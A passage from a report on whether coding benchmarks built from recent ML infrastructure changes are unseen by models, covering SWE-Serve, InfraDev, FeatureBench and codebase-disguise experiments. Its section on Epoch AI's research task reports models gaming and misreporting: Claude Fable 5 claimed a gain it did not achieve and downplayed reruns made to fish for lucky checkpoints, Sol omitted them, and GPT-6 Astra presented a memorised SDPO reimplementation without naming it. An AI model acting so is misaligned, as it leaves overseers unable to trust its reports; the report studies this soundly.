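usable tasks = tasks per month × (months from cutoff to test − months to build a task)

An automated benchmark that produces 50 tasks a month and takes one month to build them would have 50 × (6 − 1) = 250 usable tasks six months after a model's cutoff. If the model solves half of them, the standard error is about 3.2 points. A hand-built set of ML infrastructure tasks might add seven a month, roughly the yield of SWE-Serve, and take two months to build each one. Three months after the cutoff, it would have 7 × (3 − 2) = 7 usable tasks. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be about 19 points, so the score would be compatible with almost any skill level from poor to excellent.

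The result depends heavily on which cutoff the tester accepts. The table below applies the formula to models tested on the day of their release, using the dates that Li and colleagues collected. Where a developer gives only a month, the count starts at the end of that month.

| Model and date counted from | Months to release | Tasks at 50 a month, one month to build | Tasks at 7 a month, two months to build |
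|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reliable knowledge | 7.5 | 325 | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, training data | 2.5 | 75 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stated cutoff | 4.7 | 185 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, stated cutoff | 4.1 | 155 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, latest collection date | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, training data | 3.3 | 115 | 9 |

Waiting helps because each extra month adds 50 tasks to the automated benchmark or seven to the hand-built one. But the hand-built set would take 11 months from the cutoff to reach 63 tasks and a standard error of about 6.3 points. By then the developer will probably have released a newer model. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after Sol, and Astra's stated cutoff is about ten weeks later than Sol's.

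The same dates determine how long a single task stays useful. Suppose a builder takes one month to make a task from a vLLM fix merged on March 1, 2026. The task is ready in April and, according to the stated cutoffs, new to Sol. Astra, which becomes OpenAI's newest model on September 3, may have trained on the fix. The task is therefore safe for testing OpenAI's newest model for about five months, or four if it takes two months to build. After that it is still valid for Sol, but fewer people will want to know Sol's score.

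Comparing models from several developers shortens the window further, because a task has to be newer than the latest cutoff among them. *CoArena* (2026), a design for comparing AI agents on tasks that users submit, includes this requirement and almost eliminates the wait between writing a task and using it. In its worked example, two agents start on a task 45 seconds after the user has written it, so no training data could include the task unless it repeats an older one. Repository benchmarks cannot work this fast because someone must first write a fix and the builders must check the tests.

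### A research task that expired

Tasks that test original research can expire in the same way. The research group Epoch AI built one to test whether AI models could discover a new training method as good as one people had recently developed. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the task lost this purpose before they had finished writing it up.

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access. Each model had to invent a post-training technique, run the experiments and beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI then compared the improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-designed method published in January 2026 in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

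Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. That part seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

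GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study. Both had probably trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of remembering its details. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name but did not mention SDPO when presenting its own method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model fully solved the task.

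SDPO appeared less than seven weeks before Sol's stated cutoff of February 16, so a benchmark that relied on stated dates alone would have ruled Sol out as a model to test. But Sol's failure to produce anything similar suggests that it had no useful memory of the paper, although the paper could still have been in its training data.

The study also can't measure how much Astra gained from exposure. Astra is a newer model than Sol and might have done better even without exposure to SDPO. Its search for the name shows that memory shaped its approach, and Owen and Bye believe that memory accounts for most of its score. A fairer comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the information it has. Epoch AI did this by giving Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the result still fell short of the original SDPO score because the model also had to make the idea work.

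An exposed repository task may reveal more of the solution than the idea behind SDPO does. A model that has memorized a merged vLLM fix already has code that passes the hidden tests, whereas with the SDPO idea it still has to write the code and get good results from long training runs.

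## What do task sets built from recent ML infrastructure changes measure, and are they unseen?

The general refreshed benchmarks contain almost no tasks from systems such as vLLM and Megatron-LM. SWE-Serve, published in September 2026, and InfraDev, published in October 2026, fill that gap. Both use recent changes, but many of these may have been merged before the tested models' training cutoffs. Neither team reports when each task's fix was merged.

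### SWE-Serve

Williams and colleagues, at NVIDIA, looked for work merged into SGLang since December 2025. They collected 786 records from release notes published between January and late June 2026, roadmap issues that led to pull requests merged between January 1 and July 16, and a few suggestions from SGLang's maintainers. They screened out, among other things, work for non-NVIDIA chips and individual pull requests from the release notes whose authors had not recently written and reviewed at least three SGLang changes. They turned the remaining 203 sources into 156 candidate tasks, counting revised versions.

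The benchmark includes 53 of the 156 candidates. Models had solved 28 of the rejected candidates too often, and an early rule removed 13 others that no model had solved. Another 14 needed hardware beyond a single H100 (an NVIDIA data-centre GPU), such as several GPUs working together, and 14 more would not run faithfully in the test environment. Because of these exclusions, a score of 75% does not mean that a model could do 75% of the work on SGLang.

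Rejecting easy candidates may also have removed some contaminated ones, because models tend to solve tasks whose fixes they remember. But a high solve rate alone doesn't show whether a fix was remembered or just simple, so nobody knows how much this filtering reduced contamination.

The admitted tasks include adding support for new models, speeding up text generation and managing cached data. The reference fixes range from 11 to 6,077 changed lines, while the median instruction is only 200 words long. Of the 53 tasks, 41 need a GPU.

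In 19 tasks, the hidden tests include end-to-end tests, which start a real server with a real model and send it requests, as a user would. Across these tasks, 45.9% of patches passed all the tests, and 69.4% would have passed without the end-to-end ones. One task is to add support for a version of Google's Gemma 4, and 16 of the 33 patches for it passed every other test but failed when the server had to run the model.

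Williams and colleagues tested 11 models with mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that gives every model the same command-line access. Each model had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 350 steps or 210 minutes. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first at 75.5%, four models scored 64.2%, and the lowest score was 34.6%. Results depended heavily on how long a model reasoned, with Sol dropping to 40.9% at its lowest effort setting.

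The published margins of error (4 points for Opus 5 and 6 for Sol) do not include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which has a standard error of about 5.9 points.

### InfraDev

Deng and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh and Tencent, started with all 21,389 pull requests merged into Megatron-LM, vLLM and verl between January 2025 and September 2026. They used automatic rules to keep only those that changed at least 1,000 lines, added tests and had not been reverted. Experts in these systems then picked 36 that concerned their project's core functions: 19 from Megatron-LM, ten from vLLM and seven from verl. The average task changes 1,818 lines in 17.4 files, and 20 tasks need more than one GPU.

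The developers' own tests were often too weak to grade such changes. In 24 of the 36 tasks, the tests never check a numerical result. Fifteen tasks are meant to reduce time, memory or communication, but the tests for 13 of them never check for the reduction, so a patch could pass by producing the right output without the improvement.

Deng and colleagues had an AI agent write deliberately wrong patches that passed the official tests, and extra tests, called hidden probes, to catch them. In one verl task, the program should send only the model weights that have changed since the last update. One wrong patch sent 65,536 values when only 655 had changed, and the probe rejects it by counting the values sent. The team kept a probe only if the reference fix passed it three times in a row and the untouched code and every wrong patch failed it. A hollow patch, which defines the new functions but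 makes each of them raise an error, also had to fail the probe.

A second agent rewrote the task description to include every function name and behavior the tests require, without explaining how to implement them. Each of the six tested models had one attempt per task and up to two and a half hours on an eight-GPU machine.

| Model | Tasks resolved | Megatron-LM (19) | vLLM (10) | verl (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
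| GPT-6 Sol | 38.9% | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| HY4 preview | 36.1% | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.6% | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 25.0% | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The probes rejected 33 of the 102 patches that passed all official tests. Without the probes, GPT-6 Sol would have resolved 21 tasks, including all seven from verl, instead of 14. Its score on only 36 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points, so the order of the models is uncertain.

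Some of the errors would be unlikely if the models had recalled the fixes word for word. Of the 180 patches from the five models other than GPT-6 Sol, 24 computed wrong values, always because of a wrong algorithm rather than rounding. One Megatron-LM patch produced a training loss of 19.95 where the correct value was zero. A model that had memorised that fix should not make such a mistake, though it might have remembered other fixes better.

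GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each scored less than half as much on InfraDev as on SWE-Serve. Much of the difference probably comes from InfraDev's larger changes and multi-GPU work, but the test conditions also differed. Sol ran at a lower effort setting on InfraDev, though it still scored 66.0% on SWE-Serve at that setting. Deng and colleagues also noted that OpenAI's service might have been performing below its usual standard during the InfraDev tests.

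### Which results are post-cutoff?

SWE-Serve's changes date from December 2025 to no later than July 16, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists May 2026 as the end of the model's training data, so only changes merged in June or July are newer than that data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists a knowledge cutoff of February 16, 2026, so up to five months of changes are newer than that cutoff.

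If the 53 tasks were spread evenly over the period, about 11 would be post-cutoff for Opus 5 and about 35 for Sol. But Li and colleagues found that Sol's knowledge of financial facts extended to around June, and counting from June 1 would leave about 11 tasks for Sol too. Counting from release dates, as SWE-rebench does, would leave even fewer. Opus 5 came out in late July, after the last eligible merge, so none of the tasks would count as new to it. For Sol, only changes from about the last week of the period would count as new.

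The 16 tasks that combine several pull requests are harder to date, because a model's cutoff could fall between one pull request and the next. Such a task is fully post-cutoff only if every pull request in it came after the cutoff.

InfraDev covers 21 months, more than 13 of them before Sol's stated cutoff. Its tasks are unlikely to be spread evenly over that period, because all 19 Megatron-LM tasks come from changes merged within the same five months. Deng and colleagues do not say which months, so these tasks, which make up more than half of the benchmark, could all be older than Sol's cutoff, all be newer, or fall on both sides of it. If GPT-6 Sol shares GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff of April 30, 2026, only changes from May onwards are new to the top-scoring model. The developers of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM publish no cutoffs.

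No overall score on either benchmark is therefore known to come only from tasks that postdate the model's training cutoff. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that blocking web access during the test "cannot rule out prior exposure to public SGLang code". They put a marker string in each task so that developers can filter the benchmark out of future training data, but the marker doesn't help developers filter out the original pull requests. They compare the models' patches with the reference fixes only by size, which would not reveal copied code.

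The tie between Opus 5 and Sol is no evidence that later training data helped. Opus 5 had more opportunity to learn SGLang's spring changes because its stated cutoff is more than three months later. However, Sol might be better at this kind of work, which could have made up for having less exposure.

Anyone could investigate this further, because each released SWE-Serve task specifies the agent's starting commit, and Git records its date. If that commit is later than a model's cutoff, the fix must have merged after the cutoff too. An analyst could compare the two models on changes from before and after the end of May, using Sol as the control. But only about 24 tasks date from between the two cutoffs, and 11 are newer. If the models disagreed on a fifth of these tasks, the estimated effect of exposure would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

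### When nearly all the code is old

In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built tasks from finished code instead of pull requests. They ran a project's tests, recorded which functions each test used, and deleted the functions behind one feature while keeping everything other tested features needed. The agent must write the missing feature. The 200 tasks come from 24 Python projects, including Transformers, PyTorch Lightning (which simplifies model training) and Accelerate (which runs training on different hardware). In most tasks, the agent extends the existing project, which requires an average of 790 lines across 15.7 files.

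The benchmark's dates run from May 2022 to September 2025. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 4.5 trained on data up to August 2025, so nearly all the tasks predate its cutoff. The features may be older than these dates, which record when developers first added the tests. An ordinary snapshot of Transformers would have contained the code that the agent must write.

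Even so, Opus 4.5 resolved only 11.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, including 2.9% of the Transformers tasks and none from Lightning or Accelerate. GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 12.5% overall, including 8.3% of the Lightning tasks and none from Transformers or Accelerate. A model cannot necessarily reproduce several hundred lines of code just because they were public before its cutoff. Opus 4.5 might have scored lower without exposure, but by at most 11 percentage points.

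Eight of the projects also appear in SWE-bench. In a comparison restricted to these projects, Opus 4.5 with another agent program resolved 5.2% of the FeatureBench tasks and 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified. General familiarity with the projects cannot explain this gap, because it should help on both benchmarks. The most likely reason is that FeatureBench's tasks are larger, although memory of particular SWE-bench fixes could also contribute.

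Zhou and colleagues found that Opus 4.5's results depended much more on the amount of code than on the date of the task. They suggest that date had little effect because models had not encountered most of these tasks. The comparison can't support that explanation, because almost every task falls on the same side of the model's cutoff.

### Can models supply names that the task leaves out?

Deng and colleagues designed one of InfraDev's experiments to evaluate their rewritten task descriptions, but it also works as a test of memory. They gave GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro the original pull-request descriptions for the 19 Megatron-LM tasks. These descriptions often omit the names of new functions that the tests call. When the scoring included the hidden probes, neither model resolved any of the tasks, whereas with the rewritten descriptions GPT-6 Sol had resolved ten and DeepSeek V4 Pro eight.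 The paper's abstract states that "no model" resolved a task with the original descriptions, but only these two models were tested.

A model that remembered the fixes could have supplied the missing names, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only` in Django. Familiarity with older Megatron-LM code would help much less, because the names did not exist before the change. The experiment therefore separates recall of a fix from familiarity with the codebase better than most methods of detecting exposure. Both models scored zero, which suggests that neither could recall these changes well enough to complete them.

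If a model had a 15% chance of resolving each task from memory, it would still fail all 19 about one time in 20. Failing all 19 is therefore evidence against widespread, complete recall, but not against occasional recall.

Partial memory would be even harder to detect. A Megatron-LM change can introduce several functions, and forgetting one name is enough to fail the task. GPT-6 Sol failed nine tasks even with the rewritten description, so remembering the names would not have been enough to resolve them. Only the other ten tasks could have shown that it remembered the names but not the rest of the fix. If it remembered all the names for a quarter of such tasks, it would still have about a 6% chance of resolving none of the ten.

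The original descriptions also omit some of the behavior that the tests check. A model could have recalled every name and still failed because, for example, the description did not specify what should happen in a particular training mode. Each model also had only one attempt at each task.

The result is harder to interpret without the merge dates. If the 19 changes are newer than both models' training data, the result does not show what happens when models have been trained on the fixes. If the changes are older, the result would be much better evidence that exposure to large fixes leads to little usable recall. A more sensitive test would count how many of the missing names appear in each patch and compare models with training cutoffs before and after the changes.

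FeatureBench's version of the experiment had a different outcome. Zhou and colleagues removed the function names and file locations from the instructions for 30 tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex still resolved five tasks (16.7%), compared with six (20.0%) when it had this information. Gemini 3 Pro fell from three tasks (10.0%) to one (3.3%).

The models might have remembered names from these older features, but they could also have inferred them. FeatureBench's instructions still described what the code should do, and in most tasks the models could see the rest of the project. An InfraDev task usually adds something the project has never had, so the existing code offers fewer clues.

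### Why these sets are not refreshed every month

SWE-Serve and InfraDev are single releases rather than monthly series, partly because few changes pass selection. Williams and colleagues kept one task for every 15 records, and Deng and colleagues kept one for every 594 pull requests. Over the periods they searched, SWE-Serve averages about seven tasks a month and InfraDev fewer than two.

An earlier benchmark, *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), had a similar yield. The team searched 23,655 commits to vLLM and SGLang for changes that made the systems faster. Keyword searches, a limit on the number of files and a language model reduced these to 387 candidates, and the team kept 54 after checking each by hand. They rejected changes that needed several GPUs, were very old or lacked a usable software environment. They say that leading models probably encountered these public changes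 in training, and suggest filtering tasks by date in future work.

Much of the selection still requires experts. Automatic rules can find a change of more than 1,000 lines, but someone has to judge whether it concerns an important function and whether tests can check it fairly. Deng and colleagues say their manual selection limits how quickly InfraDev can grow and keep up with its source projects. SWE-Serve also needs people at a later stage, to decide whether a failed attempt reveals a weak model or a faulty test. In one review, 27 of 54 candidates needed changes to their tests or to how those tests ran.

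The software environments also go out of date quickly. The 19 Megatron-LM tasks come from changes merged within five months, but they need six versions of Transformer Engine, an NVIDIA library that speeds up training. Deng and colleagues reduced the storage for these tasks from 80.7 to 34.8 gigabytes by sharing packages between them, but this shortened build time by only 14%.

Running the tests is also expensive. Each InfraDev attempt occupies all eight GPUs on a machine, even while the model is only reading code. Based on average attempt times, one pass through the 36 tasks takes about 210 GPU-hours for GPT-6 Sol and 660 for GLM 5.3, excluding grading. SWE-Serve needs at most one GPU per task, but Opus 5 at its highest effort setting costs $17.40 per attempt, or about $2,800 for all three runs of the full task set.

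Retesting all six models on a new InfraDev set of the same size, to keep their scores comparable, would take about 2,900 GPU-hours. Deng and colleagues hope to reduce the GPU time by simulating several GPUs on fewer GPUs or on ordinary processors. They also hope to select pull requests automatically.

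## What can a model already know about an ML change merged after its cutoff?

When a fix is newer than a model's training data, the surrounding code is usually older, and the idea behind the fix may be too. Knowledge of this older material can raise the model's score on a post-cutoff task, or lower it if the project has changed since.

### Disguising the codebase

One way to measure familiarity is to disguise a project and see how much worse a model does. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this with SWE-bench Verified. They made four kinds of change that leave the bug and the program's behavior as they were:

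- A language model rewords the issue.
- The project's files, classes and functions get new names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.
- Functions and classes appear in a different order within their files.
- An AI agent rewrites the code around the bug in a different form.

For the renaming, a translation program runs between the agent and the real repository. The agent reads and types the invented names, and the program converts them back before running the agent's commands. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same. For the reordered and rewritten versions, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests to confirm that everything that had worked still worked and the bug was still there.

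| Change to the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| New names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| New order within files | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code near the bug | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

With all four changes, the resolved rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. Chen and colleagues also report a 14.4-point drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but that model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. That evidence came from an earlier experiment in which experts revealed each issue piece by piece and judged whether a model's replies contained details it had not yet received. Every model supplied such details for more than 65% of the tasks. The mildest form of leakage was naming the right file or function, which a model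 can often do without having seen the fix. For more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled part of the patch or the tests.

Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and for DeepSeek it lowered the score as much as all four changes together. The comparison somewhat favors renaming because it covers the whole project, while the reordering affects only the files that the reference fix touches and the rewriting only the code near it. Rewording the issue made almost no difference, and two of the three models' scores did not change. New instructions, such as those written for SWE-Serve, may therefore do little to hide a task from a model that knows the codebase.

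Disguising the code also made the agents take many more actions. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 actions per task to 100, and GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 11 to 20. More than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the project rather than editing or testing. On one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, and submitted the same patch both times. The limit was 250 actions, so some agents may have failed because they reached it.

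It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from lost familiarity. Changing the names would also make a model's memory of a particular fix less useful. `LedgerSuite` is probably a less descriptive name than `QuerySet`, so even a programmer who had never seen Django might do worse. Memory of fixes cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4-mini's average score also fell from 70.4 to 65.7 on 144 questions about how three other projects work, which involved no fixes. DeepSeek's score on those questions fell by only about half a point.

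### The result on newer tasks

Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder by applying it to 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. The researchers conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

The sample is too small to support that. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise cost GPT-5.4-mini 24% of its successes. The same proportion of 19 would be four or five tasks, a drop of about 4.1 points. Suppose that the model solved five tasks only in their original form and five others only in disguise, so that the results disagree on ten tasks. The standard error of the gap would be:

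√((10/110) / 110) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points

An error of that size could easily hide a true drop of 4.1 points, and detecting such a drop reliably would take about 400 tasks. The result makes an 11-point drop very unlikely, since that would have left the model with about seven successes. So the disguise probably does not make every repository task drastically harder, but it could make them somewhat harder.

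The newer tasks also come from a wider range of projects. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 popular ones, whereas a SWE-rebench batch covers dozens, many of them much less known. GPT-5.4-mini may have been largely unfamiliar with those projects, so the disguise would have hidden little that it recognized. Chen and colleagues also observed that, on the newer tasks, the disguise added more work in long-established, widely used projects, which would fit this explanation.

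For ML infrastructure, the important case is a famous codebase with a fix newer than the training data, which this experiment does not isolate. A better test would run the same model on original and disguised versions of several hundred post-cutoff changes from projects such as vLLM. If the model did worse on the disguised versions, memory of the merged fixes could not explain the drop, but the less helpful names could. The test would therefore also need a codebase that the model has never seen, disguised in the same way.

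### Is familiarity an unfair advantage?

Human maintainers also know their own project, so the original version of a task is fairer for comparing a model with them. But some contributors lack this experience. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) covers 33,228 pull requests merged into vLLM and SGLang up to June 2026. In an average month since January 2025, about 40% of the people who had a change merged had never had one merged into that project before. However, the median change added only about 20 lines, and newcomers may seldom write changes as large as those in SWE-Serve or InfraDev.

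A model's familiarity with the tested code matters more when its score is used to predict how it will perform on a laboratory's confidential code. When the tested code was disguised, GPT-5.1 lost about a fifth of its successes and used 2.6 times as many input tokens. Judging by these results, the prediction could be moderately wrong about success and much further off about token use. If the laboratory first trained the model on its confidential code, the score on the undisguised code might be the better guide.

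### Public material older than the merge

Projects often announce features before finishing them. About half of SWE-Serve's source candidates (101 of 203) came from SGLang's roadmap issues. A roadmap entry may only list a wanted feature, or it may describe the design. Its wording can also change later, so an issue opened before a model's cutoff may contain text added after the cutoff.

The proposed code is also public before the merge, but for most changes this makes little difference. Since January 2025, according to Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, the median time from opening to merging has been about a day in vLLM and 15 hours in SGLang. But a tenth of the changes took more than 16.8 days in vLLM and 14.3 days in SGLang. Changes of many hundreds of lines probably spend longer in review than a typical change of 20 lines, so benchmark tasks may fall into this slow group more often than a random sample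 would. If a model's training data ends on May 31, the data could already include a nearly finished version of a large change merged on June 10.

Maintainers also sometimes undo a merged change that causes problems, then correct it and merge it again. SGLang's notes for version 0.5.12 mention such a "reland" of a matrix-multiplication routine. A task dated by the second merge would look new even if most of its code had been in the project before. Deng and colleagues excluded reverted changes from InfraDev. That filter removes the first merge but not necessarily the second.

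### Sparse attention, from paper to benchmark task

Outsiders can partly date the history of one SWE-Serve task, which is to speed up a matrix multiplication used by the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The multiplication is part of the indexer, a small component of DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In ordinary attention, a language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The indexer selects the earlier tokens worth comparing, which saves a lot of work on long texts.

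The idea was public long before the task. LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) announced on September 29 that SGLang could already run DeepSeek-V3.2, and pointed to DeepSeek's technical report. vLLM also supported the model from its release, and vLLM's developers published an account of the difficulties, the layout of the indexer's stored data, and the GPU routines they used.

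The faster multiplication came months later. SGLang's notes for version 0.5.12 list it in a group of four pull requests, all numbered higher than the one that added support for Gemma 4, a Google model released in April 2026. GitHub numbers pull requests in the order they are opened, so the change probably dates from April or later, after GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff in February 2026. By that cutoff, however, the idea, SGLang's first version of the indexer and vLLM's counterpart had all been public for more than four months.

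None of that material contains the fix, which uses PyTorch's `torch.mm` function for the multiplication. But a model that already knows what the indexer does can skip much of the reading and go straight to making it faster. We can't tell from the overall score whether Sol benefited in this way.

Megatron-LM pull request 2440, an InfraDev task, seems to bring DeepSeek's sparse attention to training. Deng and colleagues describe tests that recompute the pull request's sparse attention and check its "indexer loss", which fits DeepSeek's design. A loss is a measure of error that training is meant to reduce, so a serving system doesn't need one. Existing code in the serving systems SGLang and vLLM could therefore help with the attention but probably not with the loss. The patch that produced a loss of 19.95 instead of zero went wrong in the loss calculation. A related project may supply only part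 of a solution, though one failure can't show that the lack of an example caused the error.

### Gemma 4 in several projects at once

When a company releases an open model, many projects add support for it at nearly the same time. Google released Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026, according to Modular's *Day Zero Launch* (2026). AMD said its hardware could run the model from the first day through projects including vLLM and SGLang.

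SGLang's code for Gemma 4 was available before the merge. SGLang's *Gemma 4* tells users to install the main version once pull request 21952 has merged, and also offers ready-made packages for the model. The installation instructions require a particular commit of Transformers that already supports Gemma 4. Anyone preparing to run the model in SGLang could therefore read a second implementation in Transformers, and a third in vLLM.

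SWE-Serve includes four Gemma 4 tasks, and what a model could already know about them depends on its cutoff. Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026 and could include the announcement and all three implementations. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff falls before the release, so its training data could cover only the previous generation, Gemma 3, and SGLang's usual way of adding a model. This could still be a good start, because the Transformers notes, *Release v5.5.0*, describe Gemma 4's architecture as mostly the same as in earlier versions, apart from image processing. Gemma 3 is a less complete guide for one of the four tasks, which is to serve a version that divides its work among 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts.

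The installed software may help even a model that knows nothing about Gemma 4. If the reference fix needs a version of Transformers that supports Gemma 4, the test environment presumably contains one, and the agent can open its files without web access.

A model can know a feature's design and still fail to produce working code. Many patches for the task with the 128 experts failed only the end-to-end tests. In Epoch AI's experiment, Claude Fable 5 fell short of the published SDPO result even when given the paper. These examples suggest that earlier descriptions of a feature usually help less than the finished code would. The size of the benefit remains uncertain, because measuring it would require testing the same model with and without access to the earlier material on a large set of tasks.

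### When an AI model wrote the reference fix

A model may also have an advantage because a closely related model wrote the change. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to write a vLLM feature, corrects the result and opens a pull request. A later Claude model, tested on that change, might choose the same function names and code structure without having seen the change. Hidden tests that depend on choices the instructions leave open will then favor Claude over models from other developers, however recent the task is.

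Such resemblance would also weaken some of the evidence for memorisation. A patch may closely match the reference because the model memorised it or because similar models wrote both.

Li, Ye and Olowoniyi tried to separate human from automated work in vLLM and SGLang. Accounts that GitHub identifies as bots opened 31 of vLLM's merged pull requests and one of SGLang's, less than 0.2% of the total in either project. Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies, opened 24 of the 31 in vLLM, and GitHub's Copilot opened the other seven. They conclude that people account for almost all of the growth in merged changes.

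The data can't support that conclusion, because an account type shows who submitted a change, not who wrote the code. An engineer who has an AI agent write a feature normally submits it from a personal account, and the study would count the change as entirely human. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi suggest elsewhere in the paper that AI-generated changes may make up a substantial share of submissions, but acknowledge that the projects' metadata can't confirm this.

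The growth in merged changes does not establish that AI helped either, because more contributors could explain most of it. vLLM merged an average of 38 pull requests a month between February and September 2023 and 797 a month from January 2025 to June 2026. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi argue that individual productivity could not explain such growth unless the team also became about ten times larger. But the team did become much larger. The number of people with a merged change rose by about ten every month, or roughly 400 over the 41 months of the study.

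The counts may be incomplete. The study finds 1,156 merged pull requests in vLLM for June 2026, while Luu reported on the project's blog that it had 1,918 commits that month. Searching directly for signs of AI authorship would be more useful than a better count. Some coding tools add a line to the commit message that names the tool as a co-author, and counting the commits with such a line would give a minimum for the number written with AI. This would miss commits whose contributors deleted the line or used a tool that does not add one.

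The effect on a score depends on what share of the reference fixes a related model wrote and how much easier that makes those tasks. Suppose earlier Claude models wrote 30% of a benchmark's reference fixes, and this makes a new Claude model ten percentage points more likely to resolve those tasks. Its overall score would rise by three points. That is smaller than the sampling error of either SWE-Serve or InfraDev, but unlike sampling error, it would not shrink as the benchmark grew.

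Careful task descriptions reduce the advantage. InfraDev's descriptions state every function name that the tests call, so a model gains nothing by guessing them. Williams and colleagues had AI agents and human reviewers look for correct solutions that SWE-Serve's tests wrongly rejected, which should make the tests depend less on one author's habits. However, AI agents wrote InfraDev's task descriptions and hidden probes. A tested model from the same family might find those descriptions easier to interpret, and Deng and colleagues do not test for this.

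### When knowledge is out of date

Familiarity with a repository can also mislead a model. Speculative decoding speeds up a serving system by having a cheaper method draft several tokens, which the main model then checks. According to SGLang's release notes, a second version of this feature became the default. A model trained before the switch may write code for the first version, assuming it is still in use. SWE-Serve has tasks involving both versions, so a patch written for the wrong one might look correct but never take effect.

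These projects' dependencies also change. InfraDev's Megatron-LM tasks alone need six versions of Transformer Engine, so a coding pattern that works in one task may fail in another.

Some public information is already wrong when it is published. *Release v5.5.0*, the Transformers release notes, gives the sizes of Gemma 4 as 1, 13 and 27 billion parameters, but the models that SGLang lists for download have about 2, 4, 26 and 31 billion. A model trained only on those notes would be worse informed about the sizes than one that had to open Gemma 4's files.

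An agent can correct most outdated knowledge by reading the repository, because the snapshot is always the right version for the task. The danger is outdated knowledge that the agent sees no need to check. A call to a function by its old name fails at once with an error message that reveals the problem, but if a function has kept its name and now behaves differently, the code may run and produce the wrong result.

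Deng and colleagues give some idea of how often agents write code that does not fit the current project. Of the 180 patches they analysed, 48 (27%) had what they call an execution or API error, meaning that the code crashed, failed to import, lacked a required name or did not match the functions that called it.

| Project | Patches analysed | With an execution or API error |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 95 | 19 (20%) |
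| verl | 35 | 10 (29%) |
| vLLM | 50 | 19 (38%) |

The share is highest in vLLM, which changes very quickly, but its tasks were also the hardest for every model. Deng and colleagues do not separate outdated knowledge from other causes, such as an agent forgetting to update a function's callers, so outdated knowledge could explain anywhere from none to all of the 48. It could also have caused errors in other categories, such as mishandled caches.

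Deng and colleagues then wrote general advice based on these failures and gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol. The advice included finding every caller of a function before changing it and keeping the arguments those callers expect. With the advice, Sol resolved ten of the 19 Megatron-LM tasks, up from eight. Checking the current code more carefully may have helped, whether or not outdated knowledge caused the original mistakes. But the advice also covered numerical checks and memory use, and a difference of two tasks could be due to chance.

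On older tasks, a model's training data can include later versions of the code, as with GPT-5.2 and the `edit_only` parameter. This helped GPT-5.2 because the tests required that parameter, but in another task a model could use a function from a later release that is missing from the snapshot.

Chen and colleagues' renaming experiment gives a rough idea of how much outdated names could lower a model's scores. Renaming everything in a project lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Maintainers usually rename only part of the code between a model's cutoff and a new task, so outdated names alone would probably have a smaller effect. Changes in the code's behavior could have a larger effect, but the experiment deliberately kept behavior the same.

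Both effects favor models with later cutoffs. For example, Opus 5's training data should include more recent information about SGLang than Sol's. This could give Opus 5 an advantage on a change merged in July 2026, even though neither model was trained on the fix.

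## Can an agent look up a recent fix during the test?

Benchmark builders make a task from a change that developers have already merged, so the answer is on GitHub before the task exists. An agent with internet access can look up the fix, however recent it is. An agent without internet access may still find it if its copy of the project contains later commits.

### How often agents look

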